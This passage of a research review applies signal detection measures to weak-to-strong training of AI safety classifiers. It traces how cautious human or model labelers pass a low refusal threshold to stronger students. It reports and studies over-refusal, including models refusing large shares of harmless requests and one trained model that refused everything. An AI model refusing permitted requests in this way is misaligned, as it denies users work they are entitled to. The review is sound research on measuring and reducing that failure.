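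If the student can separate safe from unsafe requests within each kind of wording at d′ = 3, its AUC should be about 0.98. Trained on these labels, it gets 0.87, barely better than the cautious labeler's 0.856. When it follows the majority label, it refuses 43% of safe requests, slightly more than the labeler. Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Any cut-off low enough to catch a plainly worded unsafe request also refuses every safe request with an alarming word in it, which is 42% of all safe requests. Any higher cut-off misses at least 30% of unsafe requests. The developer needs new labels or some way to remove the influence of alarming words.

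The damage depends on whether the student can detect the pattern. If the mislabeled requests had no detectable feature in common, the mistakes would average out like the random errors in the first case.

### Which errors a stronger student corrects

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that when the labeler is a model, it gives a fixed answer to each input, so its chance of being wrong about any one request is either 0 or 1. This rules out class-conditional noise and breaks the condition that error rates stay below one half for every request. A powerful enough student could fit the labels perfectly, including the mistakes, so the theory has to explain why students often don't.

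Lang and colleagues' explanation relies on neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same request. Suppose the labeler wrongly flags the Python question but correctly passes "How do I stop a script that is still running?" and several similar questions. A student that treats all of these alike can't copy the one mistake without getting the others wrong, so it has lower error on the training labels if it passes the Python question too. Their bounds apply when wrongly labeled inputs have enough correctly labeled neighbors, when the student usually gives neighbors the same answer, and when the labeler is wrong on less than half of each class. In one of their examples, an earlier bound from research on labels produced by simple rules does not guarantee such improvement. It limits the student's error rate only to 4α(1 − α), where α is the labeler's error rate, so a labeler that is wrong a quarter of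 the time could have a student that is wrong three quarters of the time.

What the student learns depends on how it represents its inputs. Lang and colleagues consider a labeler that marks a text as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that represents a text only by which words it contains can match these labels perfectly by giving weight to those two words, and it then learns nothing more. A simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, does better than the labeler's rule. A strong language model is much more like the second student, which is a reason to hope that it will not copy a labeler's reaction to alarming words. But it also has access to the individual words, and if the labeler reacts to them consistently, copying that reaction is the easiest way to match the labels.

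Neighboring labels do less to correct errors caused by the labeler's caution. In the example with a fixed cut point, 31% of safe requests lie above severity 1, and the labeler flags more than half of the requests at each severity in that region. When it wrongly flags a request there, most of the neighboring requests are flagged too, so the student can't use them to correct the error.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the division exact for a simpler kind of student, one that fits a linear model by minimizing squared error. They split the labeler's error into a part that the student's model can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. In the basic case,

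student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the labeler's error that the student can represent

where each term is a mean squared error. Two equally accurate labelers can therefore be worth very different amounts to a student. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the weak labelers have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

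For safety labels, this result suggests that caution is among the easiest errors to inherit. A labeler that scores every request's risk a little too high adds a constant, which any linear model with an intercept can represent. A reaction to particular words is nearly as simple. Scattered mistakes about unusual requests are harder to represent, so the student is less likely to learn them. Li and Cai's proofs do not cover fine-tuning a whole language model, where the student can change its own representation, so the prediction is reasonable but unproven for such students.

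They also show that weak labels alone may not reveal whether a student has improved on its labeler. They construct two worlds with the same inputs and weak labels but different correct answers. The student beats its labeler in one world and does worse in the other, and no amount of unlabeled data can show which world is real. Similarly, a developer who sees a labeler flag 65% of requests needs at least a few reliable labels to tell whether the labeler is cautious or the requests are dangerous.

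Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, are more pessimistic about biased labels. In their framework, a pretrained model contains several "concepts", or ways of responding, and alignment changes only how often it uses each one. If a student is trained on a combination of its original data and weak labels, and both are biased, its error stays above a minimum set by those biases, however much data it gets.

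Somerstep and colleagues then examine label refinement, in which the strong model first reads some weakly labeled examples and uses them to write better labels for itself. This helps because the weak labels only have to show which concept is wanted. But the strong model can still infer the wrong concept, and the refined labels then differ from the correct ones even with unlimited data. A cautious labeler could plausibly cause this kind of mistake, because a long list of its labels looks like evidence that the developer wants a strict policy. The researchers describe a procedure that converges on the right answer, but they call it idealized and doubt it would be practical for real tasks.

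These results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about the weak labeler's errors. Lang and colleagues assume that correct labels surround the wrong ones, which is often true when the errors come from confusion. Somerstep and colleagues assume a bias that persists across the data, which fits errors that come from caution.

### Limited data, training losses and early stopping

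With a finite number of labels, the labeler's confusion does harm the student. In Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee for one of their corrected losses, the part of the error bound that comes from limited data is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1). That factor is about 2 for the cautious labeler and 5 for the confused one. Bounds of this kind usually shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the precision of correct labels would take very roughly 4 times as many labels from the cautious labeler and 25 times as many from the confused one. A student that gets too few labels from the confused labeler will be poor at telling safe from unsafe, which will look to its developer like inherited confusion. More labels would fix this, but they would only make a student of the cautious labeler learn the wrong threshold more precisely.

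The ranking results also describe the best possible student, but what a real student learns depends on its training loss. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, find that noisy labels are guaranteed to leave the best ranking unchanged if the loss is symmetric, meaning that a score's losses under the two labels always add up to the same constant. With other losses, extra terms can move the optimum. The logistic loss, a standard choice for classifiers, is not symmetric. Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, shows that under this loss a perfect but very confident scorer can do worse on noisy labels than a random one.

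The cautious labeler illustrates the problem. On an even mix of safe and unsafe examples, a quarter of its labels are wrong. A student that always gives the true answer 99.9% probability has an average logistic loss of about 1.75 on these labels, while one that always gives 50% has a loss of 0.69. A flexible student can avoid the higher loss by lowering its confidence to match the label frequencies, which keeps the ranking intact. A student that is too simple to do this, or that stops training well short of the optimum, is not guaranteed to keep the ranking intact. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that scores trained with symmetric losses can't be converted back into probabilities. That makes it harder to choose a cut-off based on how bad each kind of mistake is. Haddad suggests training the ranking on the plentiful noisy labels and choosing the cut-off on a small clean set.

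A large model that trains on the same labels many times can also memorize them one by one, and it then reproduces the labeler's mistakes instead of averaging them out. Stopping training early limits this, and Li and Cai list it among the established explanations for students that outperform their labelers. Early stopping probably does less to keep the student from inheriting the labeler's caution, because models tend to learn broad patterns before individual exceptions, and a general lean toward refusal is a broad pattern.

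Early stopping also leaves the student closer to where it started. Li and Cai's analysis covers a linear student that starts from zero and stops early, but they note that any other starting point adds an offset, which needs separate treatment. After brief training on a strict labeler's labels, a language model with earlier safety training may have a threshold between its old one and the labeler's. This would look like resistance to the labeler's caution, but the cause would be incomplete training.

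## Human safety raters and the models trained on their judgments

When people supply the labels, what a student model can inherit depends on whether those people differ in threshold, in discrimination or in both. The best public data on this come from DICES, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating from that rater. The team dropped 19 raters whose work looked careless, for instance because they gave every conversation the same label. The other 104 rated conversations unsafe 33% of the time.

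Google's in-house safety experts labeled the same conversations and found half of them unsafe. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the experts' labels with the raters' majority vote. The majority flagged 40% of the conversations that the experts called unsafe and 8% of those they called safe. With the experts as the reference, d′ is 1.15 and c is +0.83, so these raters as a group were permissive, even though the one-"yes" rule gave each rater 16 chances to flag a conversation.

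The individual raters were probably less permissive than their majority. Wang and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.20 between single raters and experts. When the reference labels are split evenly, this statistic is roughly the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Since the two rates also have to average about 33%, a typical rater must have flagged about 43% of the unsafe conversations and 23% of the safe ones, which gives d′ ≈ 0.6 and c ≈ +0.45. These figures are rough, and pooling raters with different thresholds understates d′, but they fit the prediction that a majority vote cancels noise and exaggerates any bias the raters share.

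The reasons raters gave suggest that the gap between the crowd and the experts has more than one cause. Experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, in 24.6% of conversations and the crowd in 11.6%, but the two groups' judgments of unfair bias were reasonably correlated, which looks like a difference in threshold. The groups flagged violations of company policy in similar shares of conversations, but often not the same ones, and the correlation was only 0.39. A different threshold can't explain that disagreement, so the crowd either knew the policy less well than the experts or understood it differently.

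### How much individual raters differ

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) estimated each rater's threshold and how strongly the rater responds to severity. They used DICES ratings from 252 people in the United States and India, limited to the 656 conversations that experts had graded as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme. Their model is close to the signal detection model, with normally distributed noise and fixed cut points between "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe".

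Raters' thresholds varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 0.88 on a scale where 1 is the noise in a single rating (converted from the exponentials in the published table). For a typical rater, going from a benign conversation to an extreme one adds only about 0.6 on the same scale. The difference between an average rater and a moderately strict one therefore mattered more than the difference between a benign conversation and an extreme one. Raters varied less in how strongly they responded to severity, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 around the typical 0.6.

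The estimate of 0.6 probably understates how well people can discriminate, because the experts graded whole conversations while the raters judged only the last reply. The model also assumes that all raters are equally noisy, so it can't distinguish a rater who is indifferent to severity from one who is merely inconsistent.

Some demographic groups differed mainly in their threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. South Asian raters' thresholds were about 1.15 units lower than White raters', with no clear difference in how they responded to severity. Part of that gap may reflect differences between countries, which the model does not include. Indigenous raters were the main exception, as their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. If benign conversations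 count as safe and extreme ones as unsafe, d′ is about 0.9 for Indigenous raters and 0.6 for White raters. With only ten Indigenous raters, the estimate for that group is imprecise.

### Ordering and discrimination on a graded scale

A yes-or-no rating shows little about how severe a person thinks something is, so some developers ask for a score instead. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) model such scores in two steps in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. An item has a true severity V, which rater j perceives as f_j(V). The rater then gives a score from 0 to 4 based on this perception, and for any score k, the probability of giving at least k never falls as perceived severity rises. Each rater may have a different f_j, so the model does not assume that all raters share a scale.

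No one can observe V directly, so Mishra and colleagues compare each rater or group with a yes-or-no reference. The reference is either the labels of trained raters who follow written guidelines or the scores of the rest of the crowd. They then calculate two metrics:

- Monotonic precision area measures ordering. It looks at the share of items at each score that the reference calls unsafe, rewards increases in that share from one score to the next, and penalizes decreases.
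- Weighted recall area measures discrimination. It is the sum, over all scores s, of P(score < s given safe) × P(score = s given unsafe).

The weighted recall area is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a strictly higher score than a random safe one. AUC counts ties as half, but weighted recall area doesn't count them at all, so it also depends on the rater's threshold. For yes-or-no ratings, it equals the hit rate times the correct acceptance rate, which is 0.54 for the cautious labeler from the first section and 0.60 for the neutral one, although both have d′ = 1.5. In Mishra and colleagues' simulations, raters who shifted many scores downward lost weighted recall area but kept almost all their monotonic precision area. Neither metric isolates a threshold, so the results can't show directly which groups are more cautious.

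Mishra and colleagues applied the metrics to two public datasets, one of AI-generated images and one of 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. For the images, they grouped raters by ethnicity, age and gender and used each group's most common score for each image. With trained raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores, but their discrimination scores were about as high as the other groups'. On sexual content, for instance, the ordering metric ranged from 0.34 for Latinx raters to 0.45 for White raters, while the discrimination metric was between 0.62 and 0.66 for all five ethnic groups. These groups agreed fairly well on the broad division between safe and unsafe but used the steps of the scale differently.

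Black groups scored lowest on both metrics when the rest of the crowd was the reference, but not when trained raters were. Mishra and colleagues suggest this may be because the guidelines cover harms to historically marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does. The ratings were the same in both comparisons, so a low discrimination score can mean that a group has a different idea of harm from the reference raters, not that it is confused.

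In the toxicity data, LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower ordering scores. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two metrics combined. The comments came from websites where people of that age are the most active users, so familiarity with the slang may have helped them.

### When a lower threshold reflects values

Two raters who perceive every request identically can set different thresholds and both be right, because the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If d′ = 1.5 and half the requests are unsafe, a rater who thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false refusal should flag 63% of safe requests, while one who thinks they are equally bad should flag 23%.

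People who expect to be harmed by an unsafe answer have reason to give misses more weight. In one DICES conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Wang and colleagues report that 71% of Black raters and 44% of White raters called this unsafe, as did the experts. Homan and colleagues, who give the figures as 70% and 36%, suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. Aroyo and colleagues also decline to treat such differences as bias that developers should remove by default.

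Experts can also have an unusual threshold. They marked one conversation about Fourth of July fireworks as unsafe because it discussed regulated goods, although fireworks laws vary between American states. Wang and colleagues argue that both groups have expertise, experts in company policy and crowds in lived experience. They cite research in which community members recognized gang-related items in Twitter images that trained social work students had missed, so local knowledge improved their discrimination and not just their caution.

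This defense of lower thresholds is strongest when a developer asks raters what they themselves find harmful. If raters are asked to apply a written policy, flagging something the policy allows is a mistake, whatever the motive. Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge that sincere disagreement is hard to distinguish from carelessness or the effects of a badly designed task.

A student trained on pooled labels gets no information about who supplied each one. If it follows the majority, it learns roughly the threshold of the middle rater. For the lynching conversation, it would learn to label the reply safe if the raters were White and unsafe if they were Black. A developer who chooses the raters therefore also chooses the threshold, unless the training method estimates each rater's threshold and corrects for it.

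### OpenAI's human safety data

Mishra and colleagues warn that raters' habits can pass into training data and cause false refusals, but they did not test this by training a model. Mu and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on safety data from experienced annotators, who had labeled similar prompts for several months. The annotators had detailed instructions for scoring answers from 1 to 7. When the model should refuse a prompt, a perfect refusal earned a 7, a long-winded one earned less, and an answer with disallowed content earned a 1.

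The instructions still left gaps. In one experiment, some annotators favored answers that gave people at risk of self-harm an American suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. The instructions also asked for diverse answers to each prompt without saying how many of the answers to safe prompts should be refusals. As a result, the data contained too few badly rated refusals, and the first model refused everything. Human safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause this. To fix it, the team replaced one imperfect answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a prepared list of about 50. The annotators' judgments of the other answers did not change, so the drop in false refusals that followed is little evidence about the annotators' thresholds.

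The team's alternative, rule-based rewards, moves most of the judging to a language model. Researchers break the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and the model estimates the probability that each is true. A linear formula combines these probabilities into a score. The researchers fit its weights so that ideal answers rank above flawed ones, and flawed ones above answers with disallowed content. During training, they add this score to the score from a reward model that judges only helpfulness. They hand-labeled 518 answers, which they used to tune the grading model's prompts.

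The table compares the two methods with a model trained without safety data. The first three result columns come from a human evaluation. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of answers free of disallowed content and the share of safe prompts the model did not refuse. The last two columns are estimates from a separate automated test. They use the share of answers free of disallowed content as the hit rate.

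| Safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe prompts refused | F1 | Approximate d′ | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 1.9% | 95.8 | 3.1 | +0.45 |
| Human ratings | 100% | 15.3% | 91.7 | 3.4 | −0.67 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 3.0% | 97.1 | 3.2 | +0.04 |

The rules produced a much better model than the human ratings did, as measured by F1. But the estimates of d′ are close together, and the model trained on human ratings has the highest. The models differ in their thresholds. On this reading, the annotators' data made the model more cautious without damaging its ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

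The hit rates behind these estimates are approximate, because a model can avoid disallowed content without refusing. The measure also appears to include answers to safe prompts, which rarely contain such content. If all the disallowed content came from answers to unsafe prompts, d′ would be between about 2.7 and 3.1, and the three thresholds would keep their order and spacing.

Mu and colleagues got cleaner evidence from an experiment on a smaller model, in which they kept the reward model trained on human ratings and added the rules to it. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 24.7% to 8.3%, while the share of answers free of disallowed content fell only from 99.3% to 96.2%. (The published table of raw results seems to have these two column headings swapped.) By the same approximation, c rises from −0.9 to −0.2 and d′ stays at about 3.1 or 3.2, so the added rules made the model less cautious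 but left it about as able to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

Cutting the human data to 518 answers, to match the number used for the rules, had a different effect. The resulting model did slightly worse on both safe and unsafe prompts than the model trained on all the human data. The theory predicts this when there are too few noisy labels, but the comparison is not exact because different annotators supplied the 518 answers.

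The false refusals also seem to have been concentrated on borderline prompts. The model trained on human ratings refused only 4.5% of the alarming-sounding safe prompts in XSTest. The human evaluation combined those prompts with real user prompts that had triggered a moderation filter but were considered safe by evaluators. The model refused 15.3% of the combined set, so it must have refused a much larger share of the flagged prompts, roughly four in ten if the two tests are comparable. Annotators with a low threshold for calling a prompt unsafe would produce this pattern, but so would random labeling errors, because the student would still refuse any prompt with a modest chance of being harmful.

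None of these results shows that the model took its threshold from the annotators. Mu and colleagues did not publish hit and false alarm rates for the annotators, who scored answers rather than requests. Besides using different judges, the human and rule-based methods used different example answers and sometimes disagreed about which prompts were safe to answer. Human labels agreed on 85% of the prompts that the automated labels marked as safe to answer. The rules rewarded the model directly, whereas the human ratings were first used to train a reward model, which could distort them. Safety and overrefusal also rose and fell together when the team varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer. A developer could therefore get an overcautious model from annotators whose thresholds were neutral.

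## Weak-to-strong experiments and what they can show about thresholds

Replacing human annotators with a small model removes many of these complications. Researchers can choose tasks with known correct answers, give every student the same examples, and vary the sizes of the labeler and the student separately. Burns and colleagues designed the standard experiment of this kind, and most later studies follow it. Most also report only accuracy, which is a poor guide to thresholds.

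### How the experiment works

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that span seven orders of magnitude in training compute. For each language task, a small model learned from correct labels for half of the data and supplied a larger one with probabilities as labels for the other half. Another copy of the larger model learned from correct labels, which showed how well it could do (the "strong ceiling"). Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

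gap recovered = (student's accuracy − labeler's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − labeler's accuracy)

A student no better than its labeler scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often scored above 0.5. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest labelers scored close to 0. In reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred, students usually scored only about 0.1. This is discouraging for safety training, which often relies on reward models.

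The students copied some mistakes, since in many cases they agreed with their labelers more often than the labelers were right. Larger students repeated fewer of the labeler's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Longer training increased the copying. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points.

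The decline in copied mistakes doesn't by itself show that strong students inherit less caution, because it combines false alarms with misses. For example, a strong student that has exactly learned the policy of the labeler with a fixed cut point from the theory section repeats about half of the labeler's false alarms and only 3% of its misses. It repeats just 39% of the labeler's errors overall, but still refuses 31% of safe requests.

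### Equal error rates, different students

Burns and colleagues also made several sets of artificial labels, each with the same error rate as a real weak model. They started from correct labels and flipped the labels of random examples, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. The students' results varied widely across these sets. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. When the longest prompts had flipped labels, students started copying the errors much sooner than they did with real weak labels.

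A smaller experiment on science questions used linear classifiers, all built on the features of one language model. The weak classifier saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the weak classifier's labels, and it improved on them very little. When the label errors were random flips instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The researchers then added random flips to the weak classifier's labels. The student removed the random errors and ended up about as accurate as the weak classifier. This matches the theory of noisy labels, which predicts that random errors average out while systematic errors remain.

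In the most extreme test, every prompt included the weak model's verdict, worded as someone's opinion. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Burns and colleagues worry that future models will understand human judgment well enough to imitate it without such a hint. Such a model would probably pick up caution among the first things, because caution is one of the easier errors to learn.

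None of these label sets imitated a cautious labeler, though. Flipping the labels of the longest prompts turns "yes" into "no" as well as "no" into "yes", so on balanced data it mostly makes the labels worse at separating the two classes. A test of caution would flip labels only from safe to unsafe, preferably on borderline requests.

### What accuracy on balanced classes hides

Whenever one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, Burns and colleagues randomly dropped examples from it until the classes were equal. They balanced the test sets too. The weak models learned from correct labels on this balanced data, and their probabilities were typically well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the examples they rated 70% likely to be positive were positive. A labeler that is calibrated on balanced classes has little caution for a strong model to inherit.

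Even if the labelers had been cautious, the gap recovered would not show whether the strong models inherited their caution. The table applies the formula to the cautious labeler from the first section, with a ceiling of d′ = 3.

| Model | d′ | c | False refusal rate | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious labeler | 1.5 | −0.5 | 40% | 74.7% | 0 |
| Student that loses only the caution | 1.5 | 0 | 23% | 77.3% | 0.14 |
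| Neutral student with moderately better discrimination | 2.0 | 0 | 16% | 84.1% | 0.51 |
| Student with the ceiling's discrimination and the labeler's severity cut point | 3.0 | −1.0 | 31% | 84.3% | 0.51 |
| Strong ceiling | 3.0 | 0 | 7% | 93.3% | 1 |

Two of these students recover about half of the gap, as GPT-4 typically did. One is neutral, and the other refuses twice as many safe requests because its cut-off is misplaced. A developer could correct that by moving the cut-off, but the same change would not help the neutral student. If Burns and colleagues had published hit and false alarm rates, readers could tell which kind of student GPT-4 resembled.

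### How the confidence loss sets a threshold

Burns and colleagues got their best results on language tasks by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own judgment. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student learns from a blend of two labels:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

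The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student's own verdict is "yes" if its score is above a cut-off t, and "no" otherwise. In each training batch, t is set so that exactly half the scores lie above it.

Once α reaches 0.75, the student's own verdict determines whether the target is above or below one half. If the student's verdict is "unsafe" and the labeler's is "safe", the target is 0.75. If they disagree the other way, it is 0.25. The weak labels shape the student's ranking early in training, but after that its threshold is largely set by the rule that half of each batch be classed as unsafe. If the labeler is cautious and half of the requests really are unsafe, a student that ranks requests well would end up close to neutral because the rule supplies the correct share of unsafe requests. Its neutrality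 would therefore not be evidence that strong models resist caution. In most of the experiments this balancing made little difference, which is what we would expect if the labelers had no strong lean to correct.

Real traffic is rarely balanced, and Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that in such settings the share should come from the weak model's predictions. That is harmless if the weak model is calibrated, since the average of its probabilities then equals the true share. With a cautious labeler, it brings the caution back. Suppose one request in ten is unsafe and the student has d′ = 3:

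| Share of each batch treated as unsafe | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, the original rule | 44% | under 1% |
| 45%, the share the cautious labeler flags | 39% | under 1% |
| 10%, the true share | 2% | 17% |

The footnote's rule barely improves on the original one here. It makes the student flag as many requests as its labeler, and because the student misses almost no unsafe requests, nearly all the excess flags fall on safe ones. Setting the threshold by the true share of unsafe requests greatly reduces false refusals, although a developer who worries more about misses would still want a lower threshold. Burns and colleagues also tried simpler confidence losses and report negative results with these methods on highly imbalanced training data.

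### Weak labels for unsafe prompts

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) applied the design directly to safety in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*. GPT-2 small labeled prompts as safe or unsafe, and the somewhat larger GPT-2 medium learned from the labels. The data contained 6,421 unsafe prompts from two public collections and 5,047 safe ones. To get enough safe prompts, the researchers had ChatGPT write them.

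The weak model's safety score was 0.725, the student's 0.750 and the ceiling's 0.863, so the student recovered 18% of the gap. Pooling the votes of several weak models raised the labeler's score to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754. The score appears to be overall accuracy at identifying unsafe prompts, which is not enough to calculate d′ or c. On the same mix of prompts, a model with d′ = 1.33 would score about 0.725 if it refused 51% of safe prompts and 0.750 if it refused 31%. Anywhere from none to all of the student's gain could therefore have come from a change of threshold.

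The safe prompts would be a weak test of overrefusal even if Ye and colleagues had reported the false alarm rate. They asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts", which probably produced few harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A model might also learn to recognize ChatGPT's writing style instead of harmlessness.

A second task measured the toxicity of text the models generated. The average score was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. The paper reports that the student recovered 0.373 of the gap, but its own formula gives 0.63, and 0.373 is the fraction that remained. The models wrote continuations and did not decide whether to refuse, so the task has no hits or false alarms to count.

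### Comparisons between two answers

Many developers train on comparisons instead of yes-or-no labels. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of training with harmlessness data, where each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. A model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that the first is better. The experiments used GPT-2 models of four sizes and Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, with 4,000 examples each for initial training, weak labeling and testing.

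The study also looks at calibration, which at first seems close to the question of caution. Let D be the average divergence between the labeler's probabilities and the student's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical). For a choice between two answers, Yao and colleagues' bound on the expected calibration error becomes

|student's calibration error − labeler's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

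A student that imitates its labeler perfectly therefore has the same calibration error. A similar bound on the student's loss means it can outperform the labeler only to the extent that the two disagree, although training pushes the student to agree. The calibration bound is loose, however. Even a divergence of D = 0.01 allows their calibration errors to differ by 0.10, about twice the calibration error of the smallest Pythia model (0.049).

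In the experiments, the students' accuracy and calibration error both moved toward the labeler's after more passes through the weak labels. The largest GPT-2 model eventually became less accurate than the smallest one, which had labeled its data and was right 90.95% of the time. But calibration error measures the average size of the mistakes, not their direction. A model that overstates every risk by five percentage points has the same calibration error as one that understates every risk by the same amount.

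Comparisons also change which kinds of bias can reach the student. Suppose a labeler finds everything a little too harmful and takes the same amount, b, off the score of every answer. Then

(score of answer A − b) − (score of answer B − b) = score of A − score of B

and the bias disappears. A preference for refusals does not. If the labeler adds a bonus r to every refusal, the bonus cancels when both answers are refusals or neither is, but it remains when a refusal competes with a real answer:

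(score of refusal + r) − score of answer = (score of refusal − score of answer) + r

Suppose that without the bonus this difference averages +0.75 for unsafe requests and −0.75 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A bonus of 0.5 moves the averages to +1.25 and −0.25. The labeler then prefers the refusal for 89.4% of unsafe requests and 40.1% of safe ones, the same rates as the cautious labeler in the first section. Training on comparisons therefore removes a general tendency to see harm but keeps a specific preference for refusals.

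Researchers could measure this preference by using only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, and reporting results separately for safe and unsafe prompts. Yao and colleagues report one accuracy over all pairs, so we can't calculate d′ or c from their results. We can't calculate them for Burns and colleagues' reward models either, which also work with differences between scores.

### Biases that affect one group of inputs

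Fairness research measures something closer to a threshold. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains models on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It measures unfairness as the difference between the share of men and the share of women predicted to earn that much. A lower cut-off for one group can increase this difference, but so can a real difference in income between men and women, or a model that is worse at telling high earners from low earners.

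Unfairness was about the same in a 14-million-parameter Pythia labeler and its 410-million-parameter student. The researchers then added a fairness penalty when training the labeler but not the student. Both became fairer, but the student did not become fairer than its labeler. This is some of the best evidence from weak-to-strong research that a bias in how often a labeler says "yes" can reach a stronger student, because the researchers deliberately changed the labeler's bias and the student's changed with it. The study concerns incomes, not refusals, and reports accuracy and unfairness but not hit or false alarm rates.

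By contrast, applying a privacy method only to the labeler did little to protect the student's training text. The share that an attacker could extract fell from 18% to 14% for the labeler, but only from 45% to 44% for the student. Memorization depends on the student's own training data and capacity, whereas a lean toward one answer is present in the labels themselves. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used a version of the confidence loss that based the cut-off on each dataset's class shares instead of the weak model's predictions. This avoids the problem described in Burns and colleagues' footnote if the class shares are correct.

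Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied labelers that rely on a misleading feature. In one of their image datasets, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Waterbirds over land and landbirds over water form a minority group. In a safety dataset, the minority would include safe requests with alarming words and unsafe requests without them.

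Their theory compares the minority's share in three places: the labeler's training data (η_ℓ), the data it labels for the student (η_u) and the test data (η_t). If the two models represent the misleading feature in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful, the error it causes is proportional to

(η_t − η_ℓ)² for the labeler

(η_u − η_ℓ)² for the student

On a balanced test (η_t = 0.5) with η_ℓ = 0.4 and η_u = 0.1, the labeler's term is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. If the misleading feature is strong enough, the student does worse than its labeler no matter how many labels it gets.

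Experiments with five pretrained image models on four datasets agreed with the theory. Surprisingly, if the labeler had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced data reduced the student's advantage over the labeler. This matters for the common practice of countering overrefusal by adding many safe but alarming-sounding requests to the training set. If the labeler reacts to alarming words, it will mislabel many of the added requests, and the student will train on that mistake more often.

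Liu and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the weak labels less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. But when the labeler had learned from unbalanced data, the confident examples tended to exclude the minority group. A safety developer who used this method would risk discarding the borderline requests that most clearly show where a labeler draws the line. The study reports average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is closer to what a threshold study needs, since the worst group might be safe requests that sound alarming, but calculating d′ and c also requires the accuracy on unsafe requests.

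### Strict judges in 2026

No study from 2026 appears to report the false refusals of a strong student trained on a weaker model's safety judgments. *Trust Functions* (2026) selects which weak labels to trust, a kind of correction discussed later. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) does not test weak-to-strong training, but it reports a safety classifier's recall at a strict false-positive rate, which is a useful way to hold the threshold fixed. It finds the classifier robust to added label noise. In *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), the teacher refuses harmful and harmless prompts alike, but its student does well on ordinary instructions. The student trained on only 100 prompts, all harmful, so it never saw the teacher refuse a harmless one.

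The closest evidence concerns a different kind of refusal, saying "I don't know" to a factual question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to either answer such questions or say "I don't know". In most of their 814 training runs, another language model judged the answers. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The researchers made judges stricter by requiring a higher probability that an answer was correct before it was accepted.

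The published scores for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions allow rough estimates of d′ and c, if we treat a wrong answer as the signal and "I don't know" as a refusal. The baseline, a lenient judge's student, answered every question and got about 82% right.

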